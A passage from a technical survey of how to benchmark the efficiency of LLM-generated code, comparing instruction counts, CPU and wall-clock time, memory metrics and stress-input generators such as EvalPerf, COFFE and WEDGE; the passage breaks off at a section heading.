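Instructions also differ in how long they take and how much work they do. A division usually takes longer than an addition, although each counts as one instruction. A vector instruction can add eight numbers at once, so a program that uses it may need an eighth as many add instructions. But if the numbers come from main memory, the processor may spend most of its time waiting for them, and the runtime may hardly change.

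Instruction counts are probably a better guide to relative speed for two solutions in plain Python than for two in C++. Both Python solutions execute most of their instructions in the same interpreter, so their cycles per instruction tend to be similar. This no longer holds if one of them does its work in a compiled library such as NumPy, or builds a table too large for the cache.

### What a high correlation can show

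Peng and colleagues justify replacing time with instruction counts mainly by the correlation between the two. The Pearson coefficient, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, was 1.00 for HumanEval and MBPP, 0.99 for Code Contests and 0.96 for APPS. These figures show that solutions that execute many more instructions take much longer, but a benchmark has the narrower purpose of determining which of two solutions to the same task is faster.

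In this invented example, three tasks of very different size have two solutions each.

| Task | Solution | Instructions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | P | 10 million | 5 ms |
| Small | Q | 8 million | 6 ms |
| Medium | P | 100 million | 50 ms |
| Medium | Q | 80 million | 60 ms |
| Large | P | 1,000 million | 500 ms |
| Large | Q | 800 million | 600 ms |

The correlation over the six rows is 0.97, within the range that Peng and colleagues found. Yet choosing by instruction count would select the slower solution in every task. The coefficient mostly reflects the differences between tasks, which are up to a hundredfold, and is barely affected by the differences of about 20% within a task.

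HumanEval and MBPP supply only one solution per task, so their correlations of 1.00 include no comparisons between solutions to the same task. Code Contests and APPS supply about 80 and 64 solutions per task, which would be enough for a proper test. A researcher could take every pair of solutions to the same task whose times clearly differ, and report how often the solution with fewer instructions is faster.

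Yang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They took three versions of the model CodeLlama 13B that had learned from PIE, asked them to speed up C++ programs, and measured the rewritten programs both ways. On the default tests of CodeContests, the results were:

| Training data | Speedup by instructions | Speedup by time | At least 10% faster by instructions | At least 10% faster by time |
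|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small selection of high-quality pairs | 1.32 | 0.93 | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| Pairs labelled with how fast the result is | 1.98 | 1.13 | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| The whole dataset | 1.21 | 1.32 | 4.4% | 56.5% |

The second version is best by instruction count, and the third is best by time. The first version makes programs faster on average by one metric and slower by the other.

Random noise cannot explain the 56.5%. If a rewrite changed nothing and noise affected both measurements equally, the new program would be faster in fewer than half of cases, and at least 10% faster in even fewer. Either the rewrites saved time that does not show up in instruction counts, such as time spent waiting for input, or something in the timing favoured the new programs, and the averages do not show which. When Yang and colleagues switched to inputs designed to make inefficient code slow, the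 third version ranked first on both metrics, but its speedup was 3.01 by instructions and only 1.38 by time.

The same researchers found a smaller discrepancy between instruction counts and time in Python. They asked GPT-4o to improve slow programs, using profiles that show where each program does its work. When the profiles came from the researchers' own inputs, the improved programs executed 49.31% fewer instructions but took only 26.47% less time.

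### Errors in the counters

Sources disagree about whether instruction counts repeat exactly. *HPCCFA* (2026), which uses counters to detect attacks that divert a program from its normal path, assumes that the same code always retires the same numbers of instructions and branches. *R5Detect* (2024), which has a similar purpose, notes that earlier work on x86 and ARM processors found counters that overcounted and measuring methods that gave very different values for the same program.

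Two papers on rr, a debugger that records a program's run and replays it exactly, explain small errors in processors' counts. *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016) says that rr needs a counter that gives exactly the same count when a run is repeated, and that most counters do not. An ideal counter, for example, would count an instruction only once even if the program had to stop partway through it to load a page of memory. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) adds that when a hardware interrupt ends, the processor includes in the program's count a branch that the program never executed.

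An error of one instruction breaks exact replay but doesn't matter for most speed comparisons. In Tratt's 30 awk runs, the instruction count had a standard deviation of about 18,500 in 12 billion, or 0.00015%. The same error would matter more in a very short program, although there would also be less time for interrupts. Liu and colleagues excluded tasks that a solution could finish in 10,000 instructions, about as many as it takes to print "hello world". Yang and colleagues excluded problems whose solutions never needed more than 100,000 instructions.

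The program itself can also execute a different number of instructions on each run. Python, for instance, normally hashes strings with a random key chosen when the interpreter starts, so finding the same item in a set or dictionary can take a different number of steps from one run to the next. A harness can fix this key to make counts repeatable, but it should then try several keys, because any single key might favor one program.

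### Machines without counters

A program in a virtual machine can read hardware counters only if the hypervisor exposes them. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* reports that most cloud providers did not expose them in 2017, partly because a counter could reveal what other customers' programs were doing. This may have changed, and availability can differ between machine types, so researchers need to check before renting a machine.

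Even where a virtual machine offers counters, the hypervisor can distort them. *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* describes an optimisation in which VMware's hypervisor sometimes executes a short stretch of the program's code itself, to avoid switching to the virtual machine and back. The branch in that stretch is then missing from the count. Because this does not happen every time, the count varies between runs.

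Whether a program in a container can use instruction counters depends on the host's settings. Docker blocks the system call that opens a counter by default, so the operator has to allow it. Peng and colleagues made their measurements in Docker containers, which shows that counters can work there. A harness should stop with an error if it cannot open a counter. If it silently switched to wall-clock time for some tasks, the final score would mix two metrics with very different noise.

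Cachegrind is the usual substitute when hardware counters are unavailable. Tratt also prefers it for measuring single functions inside a larger program. Cachegrind follows every instruction, whereas perf divides a count between functions by reading the counters at intervals, so its results are noisy for functions that run briefly.

### Threads, input and output, and graphics processors

A program that sleeps for a second takes a second of wall-clock time but uses almost no CPU time and executes few instructions. The same is true of a program that waits for a disk or a web server, so neither CPU time nor instruction counts can show whether generated code waits efficiently.

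Tratt gives an example in which the faster of two programs executes more instructions, so ranking them by instruction count would put the slower one first. He wrote a program that searches the source files of a large project for a pattern. The first version read each file and then searched it. The second used two threads, so that one could read files while the other searched. Wall-clock time fell from 2.847 to 2.646 seconds, about 7%, but the number of instructions rose by about 5% because passing data between threads takes extra work.

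The contrast is greater with more threads. When Tratt ran ripgrep, a search tool, with 36 threads instead of one, it finished about 8.5 times faster but executed about 2% more instructions. CPU time doesn't reflect such a speedup either, because it adds up the time of all threads. It is still useful alongside wall-clock time because it shows how much processor capacity the faster result used. Instruction counts also vary more between runs if a thread waits by repeatedly checking whether another has finished, since each check adds instructions and the number of checks depends on timing.

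For code that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the CPU's counters cover only preparing the work and sending it over. The CPU usually continues without waiting for the result, so a harness that reads the clock too early measures only the sending. The harness has to wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock, or use the GPU's own timers.

### Different processors and compilers

Instruction counts are independent of the platform only in a limited sense, although Yang and colleagues describe them as platform-independent. Intel and ARM processors have different instruction sets, so the same C++ program compiles to different instructions. Counts can also differ between two Intel processors, because some libraries check at startup which vector instructions are available and choose their code accordingly.

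Because a solution's instruction count differs between machines, Peng and colleagues compare each generated solution with the best supplied one on the same machine. Their main score depends only on whether the generated solution is correct and needs fewer instructions, but they also report the ratio of the two counts as a speedup. Liu and colleagues also compare solutions on one machine, and their scores hardly differed across four computers. A raw count from a published table is not a suitable baseline for a program measured on a different machine.

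The compiler and its settings matter just as much. An optimising compiler may copy the body of a loop several times so that fewer loop-control instructions run, which can lower the instruction count more than the time. It may also remove a wasteful calculation from the baseline, so that a rewrite that removes the same calculation gains nothing. Shypula and colleagues compiled all programs with GCC 9.3.0 at optimisation level O3, so their speedups are improvements beyond what the compiler achieves. For Python, the interpreter version matters in a similar way, so a comparison needs to keep it fixed.

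### Instruction counts as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for a task and learns to favour those that receive a higher reward. If the reward depends on measured time, measurement noise directly affects training. *Afterburner* (2025) rewards measured improvements in efficiency and acknowledges this problem. It keeps the efficiency part of the reward between −1 and 1 to limit the effect of extreme measurements.

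Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, used instruction counts instead, to avoid the effects of scheduling. They compare each correct program with the other correct programs that the model wrote for the same task. The one with the most instructions receives a reward of 1. If N is the count of another program and N_max is the highest count in the group, its reward is

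1 + log(N_max / N)

as long as no reward exceeds 2. If one would, the researchers shrink the part above 1 for the whole group so that the best program gets exactly 2. A program that fails a test receives 0, and there are penalties for a missing function or the wrong format.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on ratios of instruction counts. Suppose three correct programs need 10 billion, 1 billion and 0.1 billion instructions. Their rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the reward rose linearly with the number of instructions saved, the middle program would get 1.91, and the last tenfold improvement would add only 0.09 to the model's reward.

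The formula also keeps small errors from having much effect on the reward. Two programs whose counts differ by 0.005% receive almost the same reward, because the formula shrinks large differences without magnifying small ones. The training algorithm can undo this. Feng and colleagues found that GRPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts rewards relative to the group, improved efficiency quickly but then lost correctness. They suspect that it magnifies errors in the reward, and they chose RLOO for their final method.

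With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 77.60 to 88.82 on EvalPerf and from 74.80 to 79.04 on Mercury. EvalPerf also counts instructions, so the first gain does not show that the programs take less time. Mercury does measure time, but it gives failed programs a score of zero, and the model solved 90.78% of its tasks, up from 77.20%. Much of the second gain could therefore come from solving more tasks.

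A reward based on instruction counts also has the same bias as the counts. In the example at 3 GHz, the program that takes 0.53 seconds would receive a reward of about 1.22, while the faster one, which takes 0.17 seconds, would receive 1. Over many training steps, a model could learn to write programs that execute fewer instructions but take longer to run. Timing a sample of the highly rewarded programs would reveal this.

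### When to use each metric

Tratt generally measures wall-clock time for large programs, because that is what people notice. For a single function he usually counts instructions, especially if he cannot take the function out of its program and run it in a loop long enough to time it. He also cites Nicholas Nethercote's suggestion that instruction counts can be meaningful for comparing two slightly different versions of a large program, since a small change is less likely to alter the cycles per instruction. Tratt adds that it is hard to know in advance which changes are small enough.

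If two programs have similar cycles per instruction, the ratio of their instruction counts is close to the ratio of their CPU times. Generated solutions often do not meet this condition. Two models may solve the same task with different algorithms and data structures, which is where cycles per instruction are most likely to differ. To check this, a harness that reads the instruction counter can usually read the cycle counter in the same run. If cycles per instruction are not similar, the researcher has to time the programs.

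| Purpose | Metric | Check to add |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how long a user waits for a program | Wall-clock time | An A/A test on the same machine |
| Compare the processor capacity that programs use | CPU time | Wall-clock time, to reveal waiting |
| Detect a small change in a single-threaded function | Instruction count | Cycles per instruction for both versions |
| Compare different algorithms or data structures | Wall-clock or CPU time on large inputs | Instruction count and cycles, to explain the difference |
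| Compare programs that use several threads or wait for files | Wall-clock time | CPU time, to show the extra work |
| Compare code that runs on a GPU | Wall-clock time up to the end of the GPU's work | The GPU's own timers |
| Count instructions where hardware counters are unavailable | Cachegrind | Wall-clock time for a sample of programs |
| Label a dataset so that others can reproduce it | Simulated time from gem5 | Wall-clock time on a physical machine for a sample |
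| Reward a model during training | Logarithm of the instruction count | Wall-clock time for a sample of highly rewarded programs |

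## Measuring memory use

Hardware counters can count instructions but cannot measure memory use, as Waghjale, Veerendranath and Wang (2024) point out in *ECCO*, a benchmark for making Python programs more efficient. A harness instead reads a memory figure from the operating system, the language runtime or the container. These figures cover different things, so two tools can give very different results for the same run.

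### Four metrics and their tools

*Peak resident memory* is the largest amount of physical memory that a process occupied at any moment. It leaves out address space that the program reserved but never touched. The Linux kernel keeps a running maximum for each process, so brief peaks count too. A harness can read this maximum with the system call `getrusage`, which returns it in the field `ru_maxrss`. The GNU C Library manual describes this field as the maximum physical memory used, in kilobytes. The figure includes the interpreter and its libraries, and it does not show when the peak occurred.

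A harness that runs programs as child processes can misread their peak memory use. According to the Linux man-pages' *getrusage(2)*, the value for children is that of the largest child, not of the whole process tree. If a program divides its work among four processes of 100 MB each, the harness reads 100 MB. If the harness runs a 500 MB program and then a 50 MB one, it reads 500 MB both times. The call wait4 avoids the second error by returning the figures for one child when it ends. The harness's own size can also inflate the reading, because on Linux a new child starts with its parent's memory, and the recorded maximum can include that memory. Starting each program from a small launcher process avoids this.

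*Memory allocated by the language runtime* consists of the blocks the runtime provides for the program's objects. Python's standard module `tracemalloc` records their current and peak totals. In an example on the Python documentation's *tracemalloc* page, a program sums a list of 100,000 numbers. Memory peaks at 3,592,984 bytes, but only 664 bytes remain allocated afterwards. A second sum, over 1,000 numbers, peaks at 29,704 bytes. Unless the harness calls `reset_peak` between the two sums, it will read the first peak again.

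Python's tracemalloc module leaves out most of the interpreter's own memory, so small differences between programs are easier to see. It also leaves out blocks that Python allocated before tracing began, and memory that a compiled extension allocates without reporting it to tracemalloc. Tracing takes extra memory and processor time.

*Memory charged to a container* is the total that Linux assigns to the container's control group, or cgroup, the kernel mechanism that enforces its limits. On recent kernels, `memory.current` holds the current total and `memory.peak` holds the highest. Both include the memory used by all processes in the container, kernel memory used on their behalf, and the *file cache*, which holds copies of file contents to avoid rereading the disk. If the harness runs inside the same container, the total also includes its memory.

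*Memory integrated over time* is the area under a plot of memory use against time, in megabyte-seconds. The Linux man-pages list fields for such "integral" sizes in the getrusage results, but Linux does not fill them in. A harness therefore needs a sampling profiler, which reads the current memory at intervals and adds up the area between readings.

| Metric | Tool | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
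| Peak resident memory | getrusage or wait4 | The combined total of several processes; the time of the peak |
| Memory allocated by the runtime | tracemalloc, for Python | Earlier allocations; unreported memory in compiled extensions |
| Memory charged to a container | cgroup counters | The division between program, harness and file cache |
| Memory integrated over time | Sampling profiler | Changes between readings |

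### Fixed overhead

An interpreter and its libraries occupy memory before the program under test stores any data. If this overhead is 10 MB and two programs hold 1 MB and 2 MB of data, their peak resident memory is 11 MB and 12 MB, a ratio of 1.09 instead of 2. Repeating the runs would not correct the ratio, because every run includes the overhead.

Subtracting the peak memory of an empty program recovers the ratio of 2 only if the overhead estimate is accurate. If the estimate is 9.5 MB, the ratio becomes 2.5 to 1.5, or 1.67. If it is 10.5 MB, the ratio becomes 1.5 to 0.5, or 3. With 100 MB and 200 MB of data, the same errors barely change the ratio, and even the uncorrected ratio is 1.91.

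Overhead also biases the comparison when the two programs load different libraries. If the harness adds common imports to the generated program but not to the baseline, the generated program appears to use more memory on every task.

### Runtimes, allocators and shared memory

Garbage collection makes peak memory depend on when the runtime reclaims unused objects. Python frees most objects as soon as nothing refers to them, but groups of objects that refer to one another stay in memory until the collector runs. Java and Go rely more on the collector, so unused objects can make up much of the peak. Java also normally sets its maximum heap size based on the available memory, so the same program may reach a higher peak in a container with more memory. Using the same heap settings on every machine removes this difference.

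An allocator, the part of the runtime that manages free memory, often keeps memory the program has released for reuse, so resident memory stays high after the data is gone. This raises the integral, and a second program run in the same process starts at the memory level the first one left.

Processes can share pages, the fixed-size blocks in which the kernel manages memory. If ten processes use the same 30 MB library, the resident memory of each can include all 30 MB, so adding these figures counts the library ten times. The kernel usually counts a shared page only toward the cgroup that first used it. The first container to load a library may therefore appear to use more memory than later ones, which biases the comparison if the baseline always runs first.

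The file cache can raise a container's memory total far above what its program needs. A program that reads an 800 MB file line by line may hold only a few kilobytes at a time, while its container's total rises by several hundred megabytes. The kernel can discard most of this cache when memory runs short, so the program may be able to run in a container with less memory than the measured peak.

### Sampling and slow profilers

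A sampling profiler can miss the peak but cannot overstate it. Suppose a program holds 50 MB, rises to 200 MB for 10 ms, and falls back. If the profiler takes a reading every 100 ms, starting at a random moment, it has a 10% chance of catching the rise in each run. Over many runs, the recorded peak would average 65 MB, and more runs would not bring the average closer to 200 MB. Taking the highest reading across runs is better, since 30 runs would have about a 96% chance of catching the rise at least once. The maximum recorded by the kernel would show the rise in a single run.

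More frequent readings narrow the gap but take more processor time. A tracing tool such as tracemalloc does extra work for each allocation, so it tends to slow a program that creates many small objects more than one that creates a few large arrays. Timing both programs under the tracer would therefore bias the speedup as well as the integral, so runtime and traced memory need to be measured in separate runs.

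### Why the integral is noisier than the peak

In a second invented example, a program holds 100 MB for 10 seconds, so its integral is 1,000 megabyte-seconds. In the next run, another workload on the same machine slows the program to 11 seconds. The integral rises by 10% to 1,100 megabyte-seconds, although the peak is still 100 MB. When memory use is constant, the integral has the same CV as the runtime.

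The integral also combines how much memory a program uses with how long it uses it. A program that holds 200 MB for 5 seconds has the same integral as one that holds 100 MB for 10 seconds, but only the second fits on a device with 150 MB free. The integral is useful when the cost of memory depends on how long a program occupies it.

Huang and colleagues describe one program from GPT-3.5 Turbo as needing 70.62 times the memory of its baseline in EffiBench. The program does store more, because it fills a two-dimensional table where the baseline keeps two lists. But 70.62 is the ratio of the integrals of memory over time. Among that model's correct programs, the highest ratio for peak memory was 2.05 and the highest for runtime was 27.70, so a large part of the 70.62 must therefore come from the longer runtime. Similarly, GPT-4's worst integral was 43.92 times the baseline's, while its worst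 peak was 2.25 times.

### How three benchmarks measure memory

Huang and colleagues report peak memory and the integral for correct programs only, both as averages and as ratios to the baseline. *EffiLearner* (2024), a method for improving generated code, uses the same definitions. *EffiBench-X* inverts each ratio, dividing the baseline's memory by the generated program's, and caps the result at 1. A failed program scores 0. Waghjale and colleagues similarly divide the old program's memory by the new one's, without a cap. For programs written from a description, they report the percentage of human submissions that use more memory.

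| | EffiBench | EffiBench-X | ECCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory metrics | Peak and integral | Peak and integral | Memory ratio and percentile |
| Tool | Memory_Profiler | Custom profiler | Judge0, a code execution system |
| Sampling interval | Not given with the definitions | 0.1 ms | Not stated |
| Isolation | Same server for all programs | Docker containers on separate physical cores | Docker container on a rented virtual machine |
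| Runs per program | One, by Le and colleagues' count | Not given with the metrics | Not stated |

#### EffiBench

Memory_Profiler takes a reading every 0.1 seconds by default. If Huang and colleagues kept that setting, a typical run of 0.37 seconds had only about four readings, which could miss short peaks and make the integral of memory over time imprecise.

Their results for 210 tasks that seven models all solved indirectly indicate the noise. The average peak was between 66.90 and 66.99 MB for every model, a range of 0.13%, while the average integral ranged from 20.78 to 22.52 megabyte-seconds, or about 8%. The seven average peaks have a standard deviation of about 0.03 MB. If errors were independent between tasks, the noise in one program's peak would be roughly 0.4 MB or less. This estimate excludes errors that affect all programs alike.

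The comparison with the baseline may contain such an error. The average peak ratio was between 1.71 and 2.08 for all 42 models. CodeLlama-7B's correct programs averaged 48.59 MB and a ratio of 1.98, which implies baselines of roughly 24.5 MB. An extra 24 MB of libraries in the generated programs' processes would produce about this ratio on tasks with little data. When Huang and colleagues applied their framework to HumanEvalPlus, a collection of short functions, the average ratios were only 0.91 to 1.06. They suggest that models learn from training data in which optimal solutions are rare, which could explain some of the excess memory but does not easily explain why models of very different ability all use about twice the baseline. Running an empty program through both set-ups would show whether the overhead differs.

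Huang and colleagues also tested other machines and call the ranking of models "rather stable", citing Kruskal-Wallis tests with p-values far above 0.05. These tests detect differences between groups, and a high p-value does not prove that the rankings agree. They also do not measure how much one program's memory use varies between runs.

#### EffiBench-X

The profiler in *EffiBench-X* takes a reading every 0.1 ms, so it can catch much shorter peaks. Each program may use up to 1,024 MiB. If all 96 physical cores ran programs at that limit, the programs would use only a quarter of the server's 384 GiB, so a memory shortage is unlikely to have affected the results. Competition for memory bandwidth can still affect the integral by lengthening the runtime.

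The peak-memory score mostly reflects correctness. For all 26 models, it is within 4 percentage points of the share of tasks solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved 79.43% and scored 75.60%, so its correct programs averaged about 0.95 out of 1. Fixed overhead pushes these averages towards 1, but it may not be the main reason they are so high. DeepSeek-R1's correct programs averaged 0.95 in C++ and 0.93 in Python, although a C++ process usually has much less overhead.

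Averaged over six languages, the integral score is within 3 points of the runtime score for every model, so it adds little information. In C++ the two can differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 43.33% on runtime and 26.60% on the integral. The researchers chose a separate baseline for each metric. That choice and the difficulty of profiling very short runs could both contribute to the gap. They say they checked the reliability of their results, but the main tables have no error bars.

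#### ECCO

Waghjale and colleagues do not explain how Judge0 measures memory. Their example output lists 3,352 KB and 3,316 KB for a program on two test cases. A Python process normally uses more physical memory than that, so Judge0 may exclude shared pages.

Waghjale and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for two models, based on three sets of generated programs. DeepseekCoder's memory ratio was 1.097 ± 0.000166 and its speedup was 2.112 ± 0.022. These intervals reflect both differences between the generated programs and measurement noise, and the researchers report no figures for repeated runs of the same program. In the main results, DeepseekCoder with a plain instruction has a memory ratio of 1.28, far outside the interval, but almost the same speedup. They do not explain the discrepancy.

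The memory percentile was much less stable, at 67.8 ± 3.1 for the same model. It is based on only nine solved tasks out of 48. Overhead may also make it less stable, because if most submissions have nearly the same peak memory use, a difference of a few kilobytes can move a program past many of them.

### A procedure for comparing memory

1. Choose the metric that fits the question. Peak resident memory suits a program with a single process, and the container's total suits one with several. For the latter, the harness should run outside the container, and the researcher should record the file cache separately.
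2. Give both programs the same interpreter, libraries, heap settings and memory limit. If the limit stops a program, record its peak as a lower bound.
3. Start every run in a fresh process and vary the order of the programs. Run each program once beforehand so that its files are already in the cache.
4. Measure an empty program that loads the same libraries and test inputs but does no work. Subtract its peak from both results, and publish the uncorrected figures too.
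5. Increase the input size until the programs' data is several times larger than the overhead.
6. Repeat the runs, including an A/A test of the baseline. If the peak comes from a sampling profiler, compare it with the kernel's maximum.
7. Report peak memory separately from any integral, and give the runtime next to the integral. Use separate runs for timing if the memory tool slows the program.

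## Choosing inputs that expose differences in growth

Start-up time hides differences in runtime, and an interpreter's fixed memory hides differences in memory use. Larger inputs make both easier to see. If one program's work grows faster than the other's, the speedup also depends on input size. A researcher therefore has to choose the size and contents of the inputs.

### Finding a large enough input

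In this invented example, two programs each need 20 ms to start. For an input of size n, the first then takes 50 ns × n² and the second takes 200 ns × n. At n = 4, both take 800 ns after startup. The quadratic program is faster for smaller inputs and the linear program is faster for larger ones. The last column of the table is based on an assumed CV of 5% for the noise in each total.

| n | Quadratic program | Linear program | Difference | Standard deviation of the difference, one run each |
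|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.005 ms | 20.002 ms | 0.003 ms | 1.4 ms |
| 100 | 20.5 ms | 20.02 ms | 0.48 ms | 1.4 ms |
| 1,000 | 70 ms | 20.2 ms | 49.8 ms | 3.6 ms |
| 10,000 | 5,020 ms | 22 ms | 4,998 ms | 251 ms |

At n = 10 the linear program does its work 2.5 times as fast, but the totals differ by only 0.015%.

To find the smallest useful n, the researcher first has to define a clear difference. One option is a difference of at least four times its standard deviation. With normal noise, the slower program would then appear faster in only about one comparison in 30,000. If T₁ and T₂ are the two total times in nanoseconds and r is the number of runs of each program, the condition is

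50n² − 200n ≥ 4 × 0.05 × √((T₁² + T₂²) / r)

The smallest n that satisfies the condition is 368 for one run of each program and 148 for 30 runs. Making the input 2.5 times larger helps as much as doing 30 times as many runs, because the difference grows roughly with n², while averaging r runs reduces the noise only by a factor of √r. At n = 10, the researcher would need about 3.6 million runs of each program, or 40 hours of machine time.

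Beyond a certain size, larger inputs hardly help. With a CV of 5%, the difference can never exceed 20 times its standard deviation, and it reaches 13.7 times at n = 1,000 and 19.9 times at n = 10,000. Time limits also restrict input size. Under a 10-second limit, the quadratic program times out above n ≈ 14,000.

The researcher does not know the constants of real programs in advance, but can time the baseline and the reference solution at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the difference meets the condition. In this example, that would probably happen at n = 512. Timing both solutions again at that size guards against the search having ended early because of noise. Choosing the size with these two solutions, rather than a model's program, keeps the inputs the same for every model.

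### Why size is not enough

A large input does not always require much computation. Liu and colleagues give the example of a function that checks whether a number is prime. If it tries every possible divisor in increasing order, it rejects the even half of all numbers after one division, and about 77% of numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. A random 12-digit number therefore usually takes only a few steps, while a 12-digit prime takes more than 300,000. A test has to use large primes to make the function slow.

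Random text can make a slow pattern search look efficient, as Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Efficient Is LLM-Generated Code?*. A brute-force search tries the pattern at each position and moves on at the first letter that differs. In random text, that is usually the pattern's first letter, so most positions take only one comparison. But if the text is 10,000 a's and the pattern is 999 a's followed by a b, the search makes 1,000 comparisons at each of 9,001 positions, about 9 million in total.

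The time a sorting program takes can depend on the order of its input. Yang and colleagues mention quicksort, which picks one element, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group the same way. A version that always picks the first element needs about 156,000 comparisons on average for 10,000 numbers in random order, but about 50 million if the numbers are in reverse order. Reversed lists don't slow a version that picks a random element, so an input that slows one quicksort may not slow another.

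### EvalPerf: doubling a scale factor

Liu and colleagues built EvalPerf from 563 short Python tasks in two existing collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They sampled 50 solutions per task from each of 21 models and kept the correct ones. For each task, they then gave another model, DeepSeekCoder-33B, a correct solution and two worked examples. The model first described the input format, how time and memory use grow, and the kind of input that would take a lot of time or memory. It then wrote a generator, a function that takes a scale factor and returns a test input. In the worked example for prime numbers, the generator counts down from the scale factor until it finds a prime. A short generator can produce inputs too long for the model's context, such as a list of a million numbers.

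The researchers ran the generators with a scale factor of 2, then 4, 8 and so on, until an input reached 20 seconds or 16 GB of memory. They kept a task only if every solution needed more than 10,000 instructions and the solutions fell into at least four groups with clearly different counts. To form the groups, they sorted the solutions from slowest to fastest and started a new group wherever the count fell by more than

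20% + √(10,000 / N)

where N is the count of the slower of two neighbouring solutions. The second term is 10 percentage points at 1 million instructions and about 0.3 points at 1 billion, so short programs have to differ more.

To evaluate the inputs, Liu and colleagues applied the same filters to the most demanding inputs from EvalPlus, which generates tests for correctness.

| Tasks remaining | EvalPlus inputs | EvalPerf inputs |
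|---|---|---|
| At least ten correct solutions | 342 | 342 |
| Every solution needs more than 10,000 instructions | 204 | 271 |
| Solutions form at least four groups | 25 | 121 |

EvalPerf's inputs help most at the last filter, which 45% of the remaining tasks pass, compared with 12% when the inputs come from EvalPlus. Many EvalPlus inputs therefore cause enough work but do not separate the solutions. The filters use instruction counts, so these figures do not show on how many tasks the solutions would separate by runtime. EvalPerf's 121 tasks are also unrepresentative of short Python tasks in general, because the selection removes those where the choice of algorithm hardly matters.

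### COFFE: checking that large inputs are valid

A generated input can break the rules of the task, for example by supplying three lengths that cannot form a triangle. For COFFE, Peng and colleagues therefore had a model write a *contract* before writing any tests. A contract is a set of assertions, such as `assert n > 0`, about the type and size of the inputs and the relations between them. The model adds one assertion at a time, and the software removes any assertion that fails on the task's existing tests.

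To test a function with a fixed number of arguments, the model then writes a Python expression for each argument, such as one that creates a list of a million random numbers. To test a complete program, it writes a generator function, because the first input may determine how many others follow. The software runs each test against the contract and a known solution. If a contract keeps rejecting tests, a model acting as judge decides whether the contract or the tests are wrong, and the faulty part is rewritten.

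Peng and colleagues generated 20 tests per task and kept the five with the highest average instruction count. This favours tests that take many instructions, whether or not they distinguish between solutions. If two solutions each take 1 billion instructions on one test, but 0.1 billion and 0.9 billion on another, the second test separates them despite its lower average. The complete programs come with many known solutions per task, so for those Peng and colleagues could have chosen the tests with the largest differences between solutions.

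The known solution ran without failing on almost 99% of the tests. With three other prompting methods, the share was 84% to 87% for functions and 65% to 95% for complete programs. To check whether the tests separate solutions, Peng and colleagues took 20 solutions per task from each of two models and calculated the CV of their instruction counts. A high CV is desirable here because it measures differences between programs, not noise.

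| | Original tests | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, Llama 3.1 | 19.05% | 27.26% |
| Functions, GPT-4o | 21.35% | 28.20% |
| Complete programs, Llama 3.1 | 15.73% | 17.60% |
| Complete programs, GPT-4o | 12.99% | 14.79% |

The stress tests increase the spread in every row, but only by about 2 percentage points for complete programs. If half of the solutions needed twice as many instructions as the other half, the CV would be 33%, and if they needed a hundred times as many, it would be 98%. The differences on a typical task therefore seem modest. This may be because a model tends to write the same algorithm 20 times, and also because many of the tests use long but random inputs, like the list of a million numbers, that do not trigger the worst case.

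### WEDGE: searching for slow behaviour

The worst input often depends on how a particular program works. Yang and colleagues discuss a C++ program that takes three whole numbers, with a and b at most 100 and c at most 10,000, and decides whether ax + by = c has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. The program tries pairs of x and y in two nested loops of up to 10,000 steps each and stops when it finds a match. When Yang and colleagues applied EvalPerf's method to this task, one of the generators it produced always returned a = 99, b = 100 and c = 10,000, whatever the scale factor. These values are close to the maximum, but they allow the solution x = 0, y = 100, which a program that tries x = 0 first would find after about a hundred steps.

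Yang and colleagues' own method, WEDGE, starts from a program's behaviour:

1. WEDGE runs the program on existing tests and picks two similar inputs, one of which needs far more instructions than the other.
2. It counts how often each line runs on the two inputs and gives the counts to GPT-4o. The model explains the difference and writes *constraints*, conditions that it expects to hold in slow runs. One constraint for the program above is that a and b differ by at most 5 and neither divides c. The EvalPerf-style input violates it, because 100 divides 10,000.
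3. GPT-4o inserts the constraints into the program as checks. A *fuzzer*, which creates new inputs by making small changes to earlier ones, then runs for an hour. It favours inputs that reach new parts of the program, so it has a reason to satisfy the checks. GPT-4o also writes the code that makes the changes, so that most inputs stay valid.
4. WEDGE discards an input if a validator written by GPT-4o rejects it or if more than 5% of the known correct solutions disagree about the output. It keeps the ten slowest inputs for each program.

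Yang and colleagues compared the inputs on 33,020 C++ programs for 154 problems. EvalPerf's method needs an example solution, and in the row below they gave it the slowest solution. The third method prompts a model directly to write a generator of slow tests. The slowdown is relative to the problems' default tests.

| Inputs | Mean instructions | Median instructions | Mean slowdown | Median slowdown |
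|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEDGE | 596 million | 75 million | 363 | 1.65 |
| EvalPerf's method | 323 million | 44 million | 146 | 1.63 |
| Direct prompting | 387 million | 60 million | 275 | 1.52 |

Programs execute 84.5% more instructions on average with WEDGE's inputs than with those from EvalPerf's method. But the median slowdowns are almost equal, and a minority of programs with enormous slowdowns dominates the average, as the gap between the mean of 363 and the median of 1.65 shows. WEDGE's advantage is also smaller in measured time. Programs took 1.6 times as long on average with its inputs as with those from EvalPerf's method, and their median time was slightly below the median for direct prompting.

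WEDGE's advantage does not come only from longer inputs. On problems with inputs under 1 KB, programs executed three times as many instructions on its inputs as on those from direct prompting, compared with 1.5 times as many across all problems. Most of the improvement over an ordinary fuzzer seems to come from mutations that keep inputs valid. Replacing these with the fuzzer's standard mutations reduced the mean from 596 million to 154 million instructions, while removing only the inserted checks reduced it to 402 million.

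Inputs fitted to one program can bias a comparison. If a researcher searches for inputs that slow down the baseline and then runs a generated program on them, the generated program has an advantage because the researcher didn't search for inputs that slow it down too. A fairer procedure is to search separately for each program, for the same amount of time, and run both on all the inputs found.

### Enamel: several levels of input size

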